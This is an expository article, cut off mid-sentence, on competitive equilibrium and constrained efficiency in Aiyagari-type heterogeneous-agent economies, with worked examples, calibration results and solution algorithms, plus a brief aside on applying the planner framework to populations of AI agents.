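# Constrained efficiency and competitive equilibrium in heterogeneous agent models, and what the contrast offers for governing many AI agents

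## The model economy and the two questions asked of it

A heterogeneous agent model describes an economy of many decision-makers who differ in their circumstances and affect one another through shared quantities such as prices. A simpler kind of model uses a single "representative" household for the whole population, which simplifies the mathematics but cannot show differences between rich and poor. According to *Household heterogeneity in macroeconomic models* by Saïdi, Cherrier and Duarte, models with many different households spread from about 1980 and had become a recognisable literature by the early 2000s. The best-known is the Bewley-Huggett-Aiyagari economy, named after three economists who developed it between the mid-1980s and the mid-1990s. People in this economy earn wages that vary at random, and because they cannot insure against low wages, they can protect themselves only by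 saving.

Economists ask two questions about this economy. The first is what happens if every household does the best it can for itself, and the answer is the competitive equilibrium. The second is what the best possible outcome would be if a planner told each household how much to save but left the gaps in the insurance market as they were, and the answer is the constrained-efficient allocation. These outcomes generally differ, even though no household makes a mistake, holds market power or pollutes.

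### Households, capital and prices

The economy has so many households that none can move a price on its own. Each has a labour endowment $e$, the amount of useful work it can supply in a given year, which changes randomly from year to year. These changes are called idiosyncratic shocks because they affect each household separately. They average out across so many households, so the total supply of labour $L$ stays constant. The basic model has no aggregate shocks, which would affect every household at once.

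In the model, nobody sells insurance against a low $e$. Such insurance is scarce in real markets too. Lee and Zeckhauser (1982), in *Pecuniary Externalities Do Matter when Contingent Claims Markets are Incomplete*, point out that people cannot insure their earning ability. Firms cannot insure their profits either. Magill and Quinzii, in their introduction to *Incomplete Markets*, trace such gaps partly to the cost of planning for every contingency and partly to opportunism, since people who owe money only in good times have a motive to deny that times are good. The model leaves the insurance market out without explaining why it is missing. Magill and Quinzii count that as a weakness of the whole approach, because a theory that explained the gap might reach somewhat different conclusions.

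What households can do is hold an asset, $a$, which is a claim on physical capital that firms rent. In the notation of Dávila, Hong and colleagues (2012), in *Constrained Efficiency in the Neoclassical Growth Model with Uninsurable Idiosyncratic Shocks*, a household's budget for the year is

$$c + a' = (1+r)\,a + w\,e, \qquad a' \ge \underline{a}.$$

Consumption $c$ plus the assets carried into next year, $a'$, must equal this year's assets with interest plus the wage $w$ times the labour supplied. The second condition is the borrowing limit $\underline{a}$. Some versions set it to zero, so that nobody can borrow, and others allow debt as long as the household could still pay the interest if its earnings stayed at their lowest level. Households maximise the expected sum of utility $u(c)$ over all future years, discounted by a factor $\beta$ per year. The function $u$ is concave, so an extra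 unit of consumption is worth more to a household that consumes little.

Because of that concavity and the borrowing limit, households build up a buffer in good years, which economists call precautionary saving. A household with a long run of good luck ends up wealthy and one with a run of bad luck ends up near the limit, so inequality appears even if all households start out the same. Aiyagari (1993), in *Uninsured Idiosyncratic Risk and Aggregate Saving*, found that the precautionary motive adds a modest amount to the economy's saving rate, less than 3 percentage points for plausible parameters. Wealth in the model is also much more unequal than income, as it is in real economies.

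All of this information fits into one object, the distribution $x$, which records what share of households has each combination of earnings and wealth. Adding up everyone's assets gives the capital stock, $K = \int a\,dx$. Firms combine capital and labour through a production function $F(K,L)$ with constant returns to scale, and competition forces them to pay each input what its last unit produces:

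$$r = F_K(K,L) - \delta, \qquad w = F_L(K,L),$$

where the subscripts stand for derivatives and $\delta$ is the share of capital that wears out each year. With the usual Cobb-Douglas form, $F = AK^{\alpha}L^{1-\alpha}$, the interest rate is just $\alpha$ times output divided by capital, minus $\delta$. In one of the economies that Dávila and colleagues calibrate to American data, $\alpha$ is 0.36, $\delta$ is 0.08 and households hold capital worth 3.209 years of output. That gives 0.36/3.209 − 0.08, or an interest rate of about 3.2 percent. If everybody saved more, $K$ would rise, the interest rate would fall and the wage would go up. This is the only channel through which one household's behaviour reaches another.

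### Competitive equilibrium

A household has to know $r$ and $w$ to decide how much to save. But $r$ and $w$ depend on $K$, and $K$ is whatever all the households have saved. A competitive equilibrium is a state in which this circle closes. Nuño and Moll (2018), in *Social optima in economies with heterogeneous agents*, define it by three conditions, which in this economy come to the following:

1. Given the prices now and in the future, each household follows the saving rule that is best for itself.
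2. Given that rule and the random changes in earnings, the distribution of households develops in the way the rule implies.
3. The wage and the interest rate are the ones that the resulting total of savings produces.

Mathematically, this equilibrium is a fixed point. Initial prices determine how much people save, and the resulting capital determines a new set of prices. In equilibrium, the new prices equal the initial ones.

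Most of the literature studies steady states, in which households move up and down within a distribution that stays the same. Finding a steady state means finding a single interest rate. *Continuous-Time Heterogeneous Agent Models with Recursive Utility and Preference for Late Resolution* (2026) defines the Aiyagari equilibrium as the rate at which the capital households supply equals the capital firms demand. This rate must be below the rate at which households discount the future, because total desired saving grows without bound as the interest rate approaches the discount rate. Höfer (2025), in *Stationary Heterogeneous-Agent Models in Continuous Time*, proves this directly and also studies how many equilibria there are. A version with government debt has exactly one equilibrium if the government runs a surplus, but an even number if it runs a small permanent deficit.

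Outside a steady state, households have a harder job. They must forecast future prices, and today's $K$ is not enough for that, because households at different levels of wealth save different fractions of what they have. They need the whole distribution $x$ and a correct idea of how it will move. With $v$ for the most that a household can expect from its present situation, its problem is

$$v(x,e,a) = \max_{a' \ge \underline{a}}\; u\big((1+r)a + we - a'\big) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[v(x',e',a')\big],$$

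in which next year's distribution $x'$ is something the household predicts and cannot change.

### A planner who may not insure anyone

Peter Diamond argued in a 1967 paper on the stock market that an economy without insurance should not be judged against one with insurance, which predictably does better. *Generic Inefficiency of Stock Market Equilibrium When Markets Are Incomplete* (Geanakoplos, Magill and colleagues, 1990) describes a planner who may move goods freely between people as in effect reopening the missing markets. It is more useful to ask whether the existing markets do as well as markets of that kind can. An economy that passes this test is constrained efficient, and an economy fails it if a planner could improve matters just by changing what people choose.

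In the Aiyagari economy people choose only one thing, so the planner gets only one instrument. The planner dictates how much each household saves, through a rule $y(e,a)$ that covers every combination of earnings and wealth. Every household still lives within its own budget. No income passes from the lucky to the unlucky, capital remains the only asset, and firms go on paying competitive wages and interest. Dávila and colleagues write the problem as

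$$\Omega(x) = \max_{y(\cdot)} \int u\big((1+r(K))a + w(K)e - y(e,a)\big)\,dx \;+\; \beta\,\Omega(x'),$$

where $\Omega$ is the value of the whole economy to the planner. This looks much like the household's problem. What has changed, apart from the adding up, is the status of $x'$. A household takes it as given, whereas the planner knows that a different saving rule makes a different $x'$, with a different capital stock and so a different wage and interest rate for everybody. That knowledge ends up as one extra term in the condition for optimal saving.

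The first best is the outcome when the planner can also make transfers. Nuño and Moll get it by adding a payment to each household's budget, positive for some and negative for others, with the payments summing to zero. Everyone then consumes the same amount regardless of luck, so households have no reason to hold a buffer, and the economy's totals match those of the representative-household model. In the calibrated economy described above, Dávila and colleagues find capital of 2.959 in the first best and 3.359 in the market outcome, where output in the first best is 1. Households in the market outcome therefore hold about 13.5 percent more capital to protect themselves against bad luck. A constrained planner would not necessarily choose the lower figure, because that planner has not removed the risk households are saving against.

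The constrained planner is a way to find out whether something is wrong and where, not a policy proposal. Magill and Quinzii note that dictating everyone's portfolio would require a prohibitive amount of information, and that the literature has moved on to instruments a government might actually use.

### Why prices can carry a harm

Even when every household does its best for itself, its choices can affect others in two ways. Greenwald and Stiglitz (1986), in *Externalities in Economies with Imperfect Information and Incomplete Markets*, call an externality technological if one person's action directly affects another's utility or profit, as pollution does. A pecuniary externality works only through prices. If many people start buying flats in a town, rents rise, but landlords gain exactly what tenants lose. On the traditional view, pecuniary effects cancel out and are no reason to intervene.

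The gains and losses from a price change cancel only if a unit of income is worth as much to the people who gain it as to the people who lose it. Complete insurance would ensure this, in the sense that no price change could then make everybody better off. Without insurance, a unit of income is worth more to people when they have been unlucky, so a price change that shifts income towards them at those times does good. No household has a reason to bring about such a change, because none can move the price on its own.

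Lee and Zeckhauser illustrate this with a small numerical example. Half the population produces good X, the other half produces good Y, and everyone wants both. There are two equally likely states. The X producers are twice as productive in state 1 as in state 2, and the reverse is true for the Y producers. Everyone must split their effort between the states before knowing which will occur, and they trade afterwards. In equilibrium, each group hedges by putting a good deal of effort into its bad state, and everyone's expected utility is 1.2091. If they all hedged a little less, it would be 1.2106, because X would be cheaper in state 1, when the Y producers are poor, and Y would be cheaper in state 2, when the X producers are poor. The gain is only about a tenth of a percent, so the example proves that everyone can do better than in equilibrium but gives little indication of how large such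 gains are in general. In their second example, people take too much risk rather than too little.

Diamond's own economy, which had a single good, passed his test. According to Magill and Quinzii, Hart showed in 1975 that economies with several goods can fail it, and that opening one more market can even leave everybody worse off. *The Inefficiency of the Stock Market Equilibrium* (Stiglitz 1982) argued that failure is the normal case with more than one good. Greenwald and Stiglitz extended the argument to markets with imperfect information, and Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that if people's tastes and endowments are drawn at random, the equilibrium is practically certain to be inefficient. The Aiyagari economy has only one good but two inputs, labour and capital, and Dávila and colleagues show that the relative price of these inputs causes inefficiency, as the relative price of goods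 does in the earlier papers.

### Adding up utilities

The planner's problem contains an integral over everyone's utility, a choice that needs justification. This integral is a social welfare function, the formula a planner uses to add up how well everyone is doing. Nuño and Moll allow a general version with a weight $\omega$ on each household's utility, and setting every weight to one gives the utilitarian version.

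Giving all households equal weight is a contestable ethical position in most of economics, but here it can be justified with weaker assumptions. Dávila and colleagues suppose that all households start out identical, with the same wealth and the same chances. Each would judge a saving rule by its own expected utility, which weights the utility of every possible life by the probability of living it. In a very large population, that probability is also the share of people who end up living that life, so the average utility of the population equals the expected utility of one household at the start. A household choosing a rule before the first shock would therefore choose the same one as the utilitarian planner. When the planner later puts extra weight on households that consume little, it provides the insurance they would all have wanted, which requires no separate taste for equality.

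The argument works only from the starting point. Once wealth has spread out, a change in total saving helps some households and hurts others, and Dávila and colleagues show that with enough dispersion no such change benefits everyone. The argument is also less clear when people die and others are born. Nuño and Moll's planner gives equal weight to all ages and some weight to people not yet born, while other economists have counted only those alive at a given date, and the insurance reasoning doesn't settle which is right. And if people differ from the outset, in talent for instance, they have no common starting point, and the weights become an ethical choice again.

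### The same solver for a different population

Nuño and Moll proved that any solution to the planner's problem can be written as the competitive equilibrium of a slightly altered economy, in which each household's problem includes an extra term for its effect on the other households. A program that computes what self-interested households do therefore needs only a fairly small change to compute what a planner would have them do.

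That result does not depend on the decision-makers being households. AI agents increasingly act for people and companies, and they too differ in their circumstances and affect one another through shared quantities such as prices, queues and the load on a common system. An operator or a regulator might want to know what such a population will do if each agent pursues its own objective, and which common rule would serve better. Could a solver that switches between equilibrium and optimum for an economy of savers find that rule? One difficulty is that the planner above adds up utilities, which in the model measure people's welfare, while an AI agent's objective need not measure anyone's welfare.

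## Why self-interested saving misses the optimum, and by how much

Households in the Aiyagari economy may together save too much or too little, depending on who gains from a higher wage and who loses from a lower interest rate. Dávila and colleagues first work this out in a two-period economy, where it takes only a few lines of algebra.

### Two periods and identical households

Every household starts period 1 with the same quantity of goods, $\omega$, saves some and consumes the rest. In period 2 it lives on its savings and its wage, and then the economy ends. Households don't know in period 1 how much labour they will be able to supply in period 2. Each will supply $e_1$ with probability $\pi$ and a larger amount, $e_2$, otherwise. Average labour is $L$, and nobody sells insurance. To simplify the notation, we assume that capital wears out completely in production, so a unit saved returns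 $R = 1 + r = F_K$.

Identical households all save the same amount, $K$. Each can expect

$$U(K) = u(\omega - K) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[u(RK + we)\big].$$

Now suppose that everybody saves slightly more, by $dK$. Consumption in period 2 changes by

$$dc = R\,dK + K\,dR + e\,dw,$$

because the household owns more capital, each unit of capital earns a different return, and each unit of labour earns a different wage. The change in expected utility is therefore

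$$dU = \Big\{-u'(\omega-K) + \beta R\,\mathbb{E}[u'(c)]\Big\}\,dK \;+\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}\big[u'(c)\,(K\,dR + e\,dw)\big].$$

The curly brackets contain everything a household weighs when it decides how much to save: the consumption it gives up today and what it expects the extra savings to bring tomorrow. In equilibrium the two are equal in value, which is the Euler equation. So the direct effects of a small change in saving cancel, and only the price effects are left.

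When $K$ rises, the return on capital falls, by $dR = F_{KK}\,dK$ with $F_{KK}$ negative, and the wage rises. Constant returns to scale tie the two changes together: $K\,dR + L\,dw = 0$, so a household with average capital and average labour gains on its wage exactly what it loses on its savings. Using this to eliminate $dw$ gives

$$\frac{dU}{dK} = \beta\,K F_{KK}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[u'(c)\Big(1 - \frac{e}{L}\Big)\Big].$$

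The term $1 - e/L$ is positive for unlucky households, negative for lucky ones, and zero on average. With full insurance, both groups would have the same marginal utility $u'(c)$, so the price effects would cancel and $dU/dK$ would be zero. Without insurance, the unlucky consume less and have higher marginal utility, which gives the positive terms more weight and makes the expectation positive. Multiplying it by $F_{KK}$, which is negative, makes $dU/dK$ negative, so every household would be better off if all of them saved a little less.

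Wages are the risky part of income, while capital income is safe because everyone has saved the same amount. Less capital means lower wages and a higher return, which shifts income from the risky part to the safe part. Saving slightly less than the privately best amount barely lowers utility by itself, because utility is flat near its maximum, whereas the gain from lower risk is proportional to the cut in saving. This argument requires only that utility is concave and returns to capital diminish.

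The right-hand side of the last equation is the planner's extra term, $\Delta$. A planner who chooses saving for everybody replaces the Euler equation with

$$u'(\omega - K) = \beta R\,\mathbb{E}[u'(c)] + \Delta.$$

A negative $\Delta$ lowers the benefit of saving in the planner's calculation, and a positive one raises it.

### A worked example

Take an endowment of 1, logarithmic utility, no discounting ($\beta = 1$) and output of $2\sqrt{KL}$. Labour is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal odds, so $L = 1$. Differentiating output gives $R = 1/\sqrt{K}$ and $w = \sqrt{K}$. Capital income is then $\sqrt{K}$ and wage income is $e\sqrt{K}$, so a household consumes $1.5\sqrt{K}$ after bad luck and $2.5\sqrt{K}$ after good luck. With log utility, marginal utility is one divided by consumption, and the Euler equation becomes

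$$\frac{1}{1-K} = \frac{1}{\sqrt K}\left(\frac12\cdot\frac{1}{1.5\sqrt K} + \frac12\cdot\frac{1}{2.5\sqrt K}\right) = \frac{8}{15K},$$

which gives $K = 8/23$, or about 0.348.

The planner lets $R$ and $w$ vary with $K$. Leaving out constants, expected utility is then $\ln(1-K) + \tfrac12 \ln K$, and the maximum is at $K = 1/3$. The formula for $\Delta$ leads to the same place. Here $K F_{KK} = -1/(2\sqrt K)$ and the expectation is $1/(15\sqrt K)$, so

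$$\Delta = -\frac{1}{30K} \approx -\frac{0.0333}{K}.$$

Adding this to $8/(15K)$ gives $1/(2K)$, and setting $1/(1-K)$ equal to $1/(2K)$ again yields one third.

At the optimum the return on capital is 1.732 instead of 1.696, and the wage is 0.577 instead of 0.590. Expected utility is higher by about 0.0007, equivalent to 0.035 percent more consumption in both periods. Full insurance at the same level of capital would raise expected utility by another 0.032, more than forty times as much. So all households in this economy can do better without any new market, but most of the loss comes from the missing insurance, which the planner can't provide.

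The example also shows why precautionary saving doesn't reduce relative consumption risk when every household does it. A single household that saves more protects itself, because at given prices its safe income grows and its consumption depends less on luck. When all households save more, the wage rises along with the capital stock, and the ratio of lucky to unlucky consumption stays at 5 to 3 whatever $K$ is. One third is also what households would save if they faced no wage risk, though this coincidence is specific to log utility and this production function.

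### When some households are richer than others

The result so far depends on everybody owning the same amount of capital. Suppose instead that households start with different endowments and therefore save different amounts $a$, with $K$ now the average. The price effects of a little more total saving on one household are worth

$$\beta K F_{KK}\;\mathbb{E}\Big[u'(c)\Big(\frac{a}{K} - \frac{e}{L}\Big)\Big].$$

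The only change is that $a/K$, the household's wealth relative to the average, replaces the 1. A household with little wealth lives mostly on its wage, so it may gain from a higher wage even though its wage is risky. With the wages and technology of the worked example, households with less than 86.6 percent of average savings gain from the price changes that come with more total capital, and households with more than that lose.

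A utilitarian planner adds these effects up over all households to get $\Delta$. The sign of $\Delta$ changes if we remove the wage risk from the example, so that everybody supplies one unit of labour, and let half the households start with 2/3 and the other half with 4/3. In the market, the poor save 1/6 and the rich save 1/2, for an average of 1/3. In period 2 the poor consume $1.5\sqrt{K}$ and the rich $2.5\sqrt{K}$, as the unlucky and the lucky did before. But the difference now comes from wealth rather than wages, so $\Delta$ is $+1/(30K)$ instead of $-1/(30K)$.

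The planner now wants more capital because it raises the wage, on which the poor depend more, and lowers the return, on which the rich depend more. Solving the planner's problem numerically gives average capital of 0.349. The rich increase their saving from 0.500 to 0.527, and the poor only from 0.167 to 0.171. A poor household's utility rises by about 0.008 and a rich household's falls by about 0.006, whereas the change with identical households left no one worse off. A household that did not yet know whether it would be rich or poor would accept the change.

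Dávila and colleagues make the same comparison in general form by letting wage risk go to zero. They mistakenly write that consumers with above-average wealth get the higher weight. The weights are marginal utilities, so they are highest for the poor. The paper's conclusion that $\Delta$ is positive is correct, but it requires the higher weight to be on the poor.

The two-period economy assumes unequal endowments, but with more periods they arise by themselves. Dávila and colleagues explain this in a 2005 draft with three periods and random wages in the last two. Households that are lucky in period 2 save more. If everybody then saved less, the return in period 3 would be higher, which would help those who had already been lucky. Lower saving still reduces the risk from future wages, but it also magnifies the consequences of past wages. Which effect is larger depends on how much wealth inequality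 past luck has produced.

When luck persists, wealthy households are also more likely to have high wages in the next period. In the two-period formula, this weakens the case for less capital. But persistence also changes the distribution of wealth, and not always in the same direction, so the sign can no longer be determined algebraically.

### The condition with an infinite horizon

For the full Aiyagari economy, Dávila and colleagues prove that an optimal saving rule must satisfy

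$$u'(c) \;\ge\; \beta(1+r')\,\mathbb{E}\big[u'(c')\big] + \Delta,$$

$$\Delta = \beta\,F_{KK}(K',L)\,K' \int u'(c')\Big[\frac{a'}{K'} - \frac{e'}{L}\Big]\,dx',$$

with equality for every household that is not at its borrowing limit. Primes on $c$, $r$, $K$ and the other variables denote next year's values, while the primes on $u$ still mark marginal utility. Without $\Delta$, this is the ordinary Euler equation of a self-interested household.

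We can read the condition by imagining that the planner makes one household save one more unit this year and consume the proceeds next year. The household loses $u'(c)$ now and expects to get back the first term on the right. Next year's capital stock is slightly larger, so everyone faces a slightly higher wage and a slightly lower interest rate that year. $\Delta$ is the value of these price changes to the whole population. The price changes depend only on total capital, so $\Delta$ is the same whichever household saves.

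The integral compares two positions for each household: its wealth relative to the average, $a'/K'$, and its labour relative to the average, $e'/L$. Across the population the difference averages zero. The weights $u'(c')$ then tilt the result towards the households that consume least, so the sign turns on which kind of income these consumption-poor households are shorter of:

- If they are shorter of wealth than of wages, the integral is negative and $\Delta$ is positive. More capital would help them by raising the wage, so the market saves too little.
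- If they are shorter of wages than of wealth, the integral is positive and $\Delta$ is negative. They live on their savings and would gain from a higher return, so the market saves too much.

Each shortfall is measured relative to the average, so a household that earns very little can still be shorter of wealth than of earnings if it owns almost nothing. Wolf and Shanker (2021), in *Play for the Rich and Work for the Poor?*, interpret the same formula as comparing the average marginal utility of capital owners, weighted by how much capital each owns, with that of workers, weighted by how much labour each supplies. If labour income goes on the whole to poorer people than capital income does, the planner wants more capital.

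Under the formula, some uninsured risks create no such problem. Suppose that in the two-period economy everybody earns the same wage income, but some people face a large medical bill in period 2 that they cannot insure against. Every household owns average capital and supplies average labour, so for each of them a higher wage exactly offsets a lower return. The bracket is therefore zero for everyone, $\Delta$ is zero however unequal the marginal utilities are, and the market outcome is constrained efficient. Missing insurance makes the outcome constrained inefficient only if the people who are hurt also differ from the average in how much capital or labour they supply. With more than two periods they will, because people who have paid large bills end up with less wealth, and Dávila and colleagues then expect too little saving.

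### Three calibrations, three answers

To find out which case applies, Dávila and colleagues solve the infinite-horizon economy with three sets of parameter values that macroeconomists commonly use. All three have the same production function and differ mainly in how earnings change over time. The optimum in the table is the state that the planner's best plan reaches in the long run. Because the plan also takes account of utility during the transition, this state need not be the steady state with the highest utility.

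| | Unemployment economy | High wealth dispersion | Aiyagari's original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital, first best | 2.959 | 1.736 | about 2% below the market |
| Capital, market | 3.359 | 4.017 | 5.59 |
| Capital, constrained optimum | 3.279 | 15.668 | about 10.3 after 2,000 years |
| Interest rate, market | 3.2% | 4.1% | 4.0% |
| Interest rate, constrained optimum | 3.4% | −2.9% | just above zero |
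| Gini index of wealth, market | 0.108 | 0.861 | 0.388 |
| Gini index of wealth, constrained optimum | 0.105 | 0.864 | no steady state |

The Gini index runs from 0, when every household owns the same amount, to 1, when one household owns everything. The last column uses different units of capital from the other two.

In the unemployment economy, people either have a job or supply almost no labour (0.01 instead of 1). Five percent are out of work at any time, for an average of 2.6 years. Wealth is spread fairly evenly, so the consumption-poor are people who have lost nearly all their wage income but still own a good part of the average wealth. Because they live on capital, $\Delta$ is negative and the planner reduces capital by 2.4 percent, which is the direction the two-period economy suggests. This closes a fifth of the gap between the market and the first best. The market's error is small.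 In the 2005 draft, $\Delta$ is −0.001147, less than a tenth of a percent of marginal utility at average consumption.

The high-dispersion economy is designed to have roughly the inequality of the United States. Workers move between three states with labour of 1, 5.29 and 46.55, which in the long run contain about 50, 44 and 6 percent of people. Someone in the top state has about an 8 percent chance each year of dropping to the middle one, so high earners save a great deal while they can, and the richest 5 percent of households end up with about half of all wealth. The lowest earners supply 18 percent of the average amount of labour, but in the draft's version of the market outcome, the bottom 40 percent of households hold only 0.04 percent of the wealth. Poor households' wealth is further below average than their wages, so $\Delta$ is positive, and it is large because the inequality is so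 large.

In this economy, the constrained planner's capital stock is 3.90 times the market's and 9 times the first best's. It is far larger than both, even though welfare under the planner lies between the other two. (The article's text gives ratios of 3.65 and 8.5, which do not match its table but fit the one in the 2005 draft, where capital was 4.038 in the market and 14.742 at the constrained optimum.)

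Output is 63 percent higher than in the market, and with this production function so is the wage. But 8 percent of the capital stock wears out every year, and with so much capital, replacing it takes more than half of output. This leaves 0.955 for consumption, compared with 1.032 in the market. The planner accepts permanently lower total consumption, on top of the consumption given up to build the capital, because the higher wage gives a larger share to the people who have least. A planner who could make transfers would never use such an inefficient way to help the poor, but the constrained planner has no other way.

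In Aiyagari's original calibration, earnings vary moderately, between 0.78 and 1.27 in the version that Dávila and colleagues use. Capital in the market equilibrium is only 2 percent above the first best. The constrained planner again wants more capital, but this time the economy never reaches a steady state under the plan. In simulations that start from the market outcome, average capital rises from 5.59 to about 10 within 600 years and then hardly changes. The coefficient of variation of wealth (its standard deviation divided by its mean) starts at 0.72 and is between 9 and 13 after 2,000 years, depending on the approximation, and is still rising. In the draft's simulation, the share of people who own nothing keeps growing, and a shrinking group holds nearly all the capital.

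### Why the rich save more and the poor less

In the high-dispersion economy, Dávila and colleagues find that a planner who aims to help the poor makes the rich save more than they would choose to and the poor save less, which does not narrow differences in wealth. This is because $\Delta$ is the same for everybody but marginal utility is not. In these calibrations marginal utility is one over the square of consumption, so if one household consumes ten times as much as another, its marginal utility is a hundred times lower, and the same $\Delta$ is a hundred times larger relative to it. The wage rises by the same amount whoever provides the extra capital, so the planner gets it from the people who will miss the consumption least.

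For the poor, $\Delta$ is small relative to their own reasons for saving or not saving, and the lower interest rate matters more. Wolf and Shanker separate the two effects in a related economy where people also choose how long to work. Capital is 3.44 in the market equilibrium and 5.88 under the planner. If households faced the planner's prices but were free to save as they liked, they would hold only 0.70. The planner's prices discourage everyone from saving, and $\Delta$, which a tax authority would implement as a subsidy on saving, outweighs this only for the more productive.

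The same reasoning shows why wealth can grow without limit. For a very rich household, wage risk hardly matters, so its consumption can settle down only where $u'(c) = \beta(1+r)u'(c) + \Delta$, that is, where

$$u'(c) = \frac{\Delta}{1 - \beta(1+r)}.$$

This is a ceiling on consumption. Nuño and Moll prove the corresponding result in continuous time, that under the planner all households with large fortunes consume the same amount. They must save whatever they receive beyond that. If the interest rate is positive, a fortune whose interest alone exceeds the ceiling grows forever, as happens in Aiyagari's calibration. If the rate is negative, as in the high-dispersion economy, a fortune loses value every year and wages have to make up the loss, which limits how large it can grow. Based on the figures in the table and the earnings process, that limit is roughly 26 times average wealth.

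So wealth inequality means something different under the planner than in the market, because the rich hold the capital that keeps wages up but get little enjoyment from it. Wolf and Shanker find that under their planner, the Gini index of wealth rises from 0.65 to 0.74 while that of consumption falls from 0.23 to 0.21.

### How robust the answer is

Too little capital is the more common finding when the model is fitted to actual inequality, but estimates of the shortfall differ a lot. Wolf and Shanker, who also calibrate to the United States, find that the planner raises capital by 71 percent, far less than the 290 percent in the high-dispersion economy. The interest rate falls from 3.70 to 0.62 percent. The wealth Gini in their market economy is 0.65, compared with 0.861 in the high-dispersion one, which probably explains part of the difference. The American figure that Dávila and colleagues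 cite, 0.803, lies between the two, but their high-dispersion economy makes the middle of the distribution too poor. In the 2005 draft, the second-richest fifth of households owns 3.5 percent of wealth, compared with 12.2 percent in American data for 1998. Making these households too poor may exaggerate how much the population as a whole would gain from higher wages.

*Constrained Efficiency in a Human Capital Model* (Park, 2018) also lets people invest in their skills. In realistic calibrations, the market again has too little physical capital, but it has too much human capital, and the result still depends heavily on where the poor get their income. Aggregate shocks somewhat reduce the planner's need to raise capital. According to *DeepHAM* (2021), which computes the optimum with neural networks, this is because poor households save more as a precaution and depend less on wages.

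Nuño and Moll confirm that inequality grows without end in Aiyagari's calibration if people live forever. A steady state exists once they let 2 percent of the population die each year and newborns start with zero wealth. Capital is then 13.82 at the optimum and 5.04 in the market, and the planner's interest rate is −1.29 percent. Everybody in the market would need 15.13 percent more consumption to be as well off as under the planner. The first best would be worth 15.41 percent, so the constrained planner obtains nearly all of the possible gain, unlike the planner in the two-period example. However, the 15.13 percent figure compares steady states and leaves out what people would have to give up while the capital stock nearly triples, so the gain for those alive at the start would be smaller.

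In some economies, changing prices does little to help the unlucky. Wolf and Shanker study one where the unlucky are effectively unemployed and also own little capital, so they gain little from a higher wage or a higher interest rate. The planner raises capital only from 4.11 to 4.12 and leaves everything else almost unchanged. In Dávila and colleagues' version, the unemployed still had savings to live on, so their planner had at least something to adjust.

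The most important assumption in all of these economies may be that people differ only because of luck. If many of the rich are rich because they are patient, and many of the poor chose to spend early, a planner would have less reason to undo the resulting inequality. Dávila and colleagues admit in the draft that their model may be too "left-wing" in this respect, since it "interprets all successes as luck and all failures as bad luck". In the published article, they instead write that their results might be quite different if differences in patience explained much of the wealth distribution.

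## Solving the two problems with grids and differential equations

The two-period economy can be solved with algebra alone, but solving the infinite-horizon economy takes a computer. Because saving and prices depend on each other, programs guess one or two numbers, work out what households would do if the guess were right, and then correct the guess.

### Finding the equilibrium

In a steady state prices are constant, and one guess is enough, because the interest rate determines how much capital firms want to rent and therefore also the wage. The standard algorithm has five steps:

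1. Guess an interest rate $r$ and compute the wage that goes with it.
2. Find the best saving rule for a household that expects these prices to last forever.
3. Compute the long-run distribution of wealth and earnings that this rule produces.
4. Add up all the wealth in that distribution and compare it with the capital that firms would rent at $r$.
5. If households save more than firms want, lower $r$. If they save less, raise it. Go back to step 2 until the two amounts agree.

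In step 2, the program stores the household's value and saving rule on a grid, a finite list of combinations of wealth and earnings. It starts from an arbitrary value function, finds the best saving choice at each grid point, computes the value these choices imply, and repeats. Each round multiplies the remaining error by at most the discount factor $\beta$. With $\beta = 0.96$, as in Aiyagari's calibration, less than 2 percent of the initial error is left after 100 rounds.

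In that calibration the search ends at an interest rate of 4.011 percent, just below the households' discount rate of 4.167 percent. *Huggett's economy*, in which households can only lend to one another, needs the same kind of search. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) explains that the only difference is that total net saving has to be zero instead of matching the firms' demand for capital.

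The search finds an equilibrium, but there may be others. A higher interest rate makes saving more rewarding, but it also lets a household reach a given level of wealth with less saving, so total saving need not rise with the rate. Achdou, Han and colleagues (2022) prove in *Income and Wealth Distribution in Macroeconomics* that there is exactly one steady-state equilibrium if nobody can borrow and the elasticity of intertemporal substitution, which measures households' willingness to shift consumption between years, is at least one. Höfer shows that for every constant elasticity below one, there are economies in which total saving does not always rise with the interest rate. Dávila and colleagues set the elasticity to 0.5, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't cover their calibrations.

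### Finding the constrained optimum

The planner's condition for optimal saving contains the extra term $\Delta$, which depends on the distribution of wealth and earnings at the optimum. Nobody knows that distribution in advance, so the program must guess $\Delta$ too. Dávila and colleagues proceed as follows:

1. Guess the capital stock $K$ and the extra term $\Delta$. The guess for $K$ gives the interest rate and the wage.
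2. Find the saving rule that satisfies the altered condition, $u'(c) = \beta(1+r)\,\mathbb{E}[u'(c')] + \Delta$, for every household above its borrowing limit.
3. Simulate one household's history for long enough to obtain the long-run distribution of wealth and earnings.
4. Compute the capital stock and the $\Delta$ that this distribution implies.
5. Update both guesses and go back to step 2 until neither changes.

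If we fix $\Delta$ at zero, this becomes another way to compute the equilibrium. The planner's version needs little new code, but we must search over two numbers.

Unlike the equilibrium search, it can also fail because household wealth may have no upper limit when $\Delta$ is positive. A grid needs one, so the economist imposes a limit in the program and checks afterwards whether households reach it. For Aiyagari's calibration, in which inequality grows without end, Dávila and colleagues suggest searching exhaustively over $K$ and $\Delta$ to confirm that no pair reproduces itself.

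### When the distribution keeps moving

Both algorithms rely on a distribution that stays the same over time. Aggregate shocks, such as booms and recessions, keep changing it. Households then need the whole distribution to make their forecasts, and it is far too large to put on a grid.

In *Income and Wealth Heterogeneity in the Macroeconomy*, Krusell and Smith (1998) replaced the distribution with a few of its moments, summary numbers such as the mean. Suppose households look only at average capital. The program starts with a guessed rule that forecasts next year's average from this year's, with separate coefficients for booms and recessions. It solves the household's problem assuming everyone believes the rule, simulates a large population through many booms and recessions, and fits a new rule to the simulated data. The program stops when the new rule matches the old one and forecasts accurately.

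In their economy, the mean was nearly sufficient for forecasting, a result they called approximate aggregation. Most households save almost the same fraction of an extra unit of wealth, so moving wealth between them hardly changes total saving. Households near the borrowing limit behave differently, but they own too little to affect total capital much. In economies where this is not true, forecasts based on the mean alone are poor.

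For a planner, the mean isn't enough even if it forecasts capital perfectly. Two populations with the same average wealth can have very different numbers of poor people, and so different welfare and a different $\Delta$. Dávila and colleagues use the method to trace the planner's path from the market outcome, without any aggregate shocks. They typically describe the distribution by three moments, the averages of $a$, $a^2$ and $a^3$, and approximate the planner's value $\Omega$ by a simple function of their logarithms. With $\Omega_i$ for the value of a little more of the $i$-th moment next year, a household that saves $y$ must satisfy

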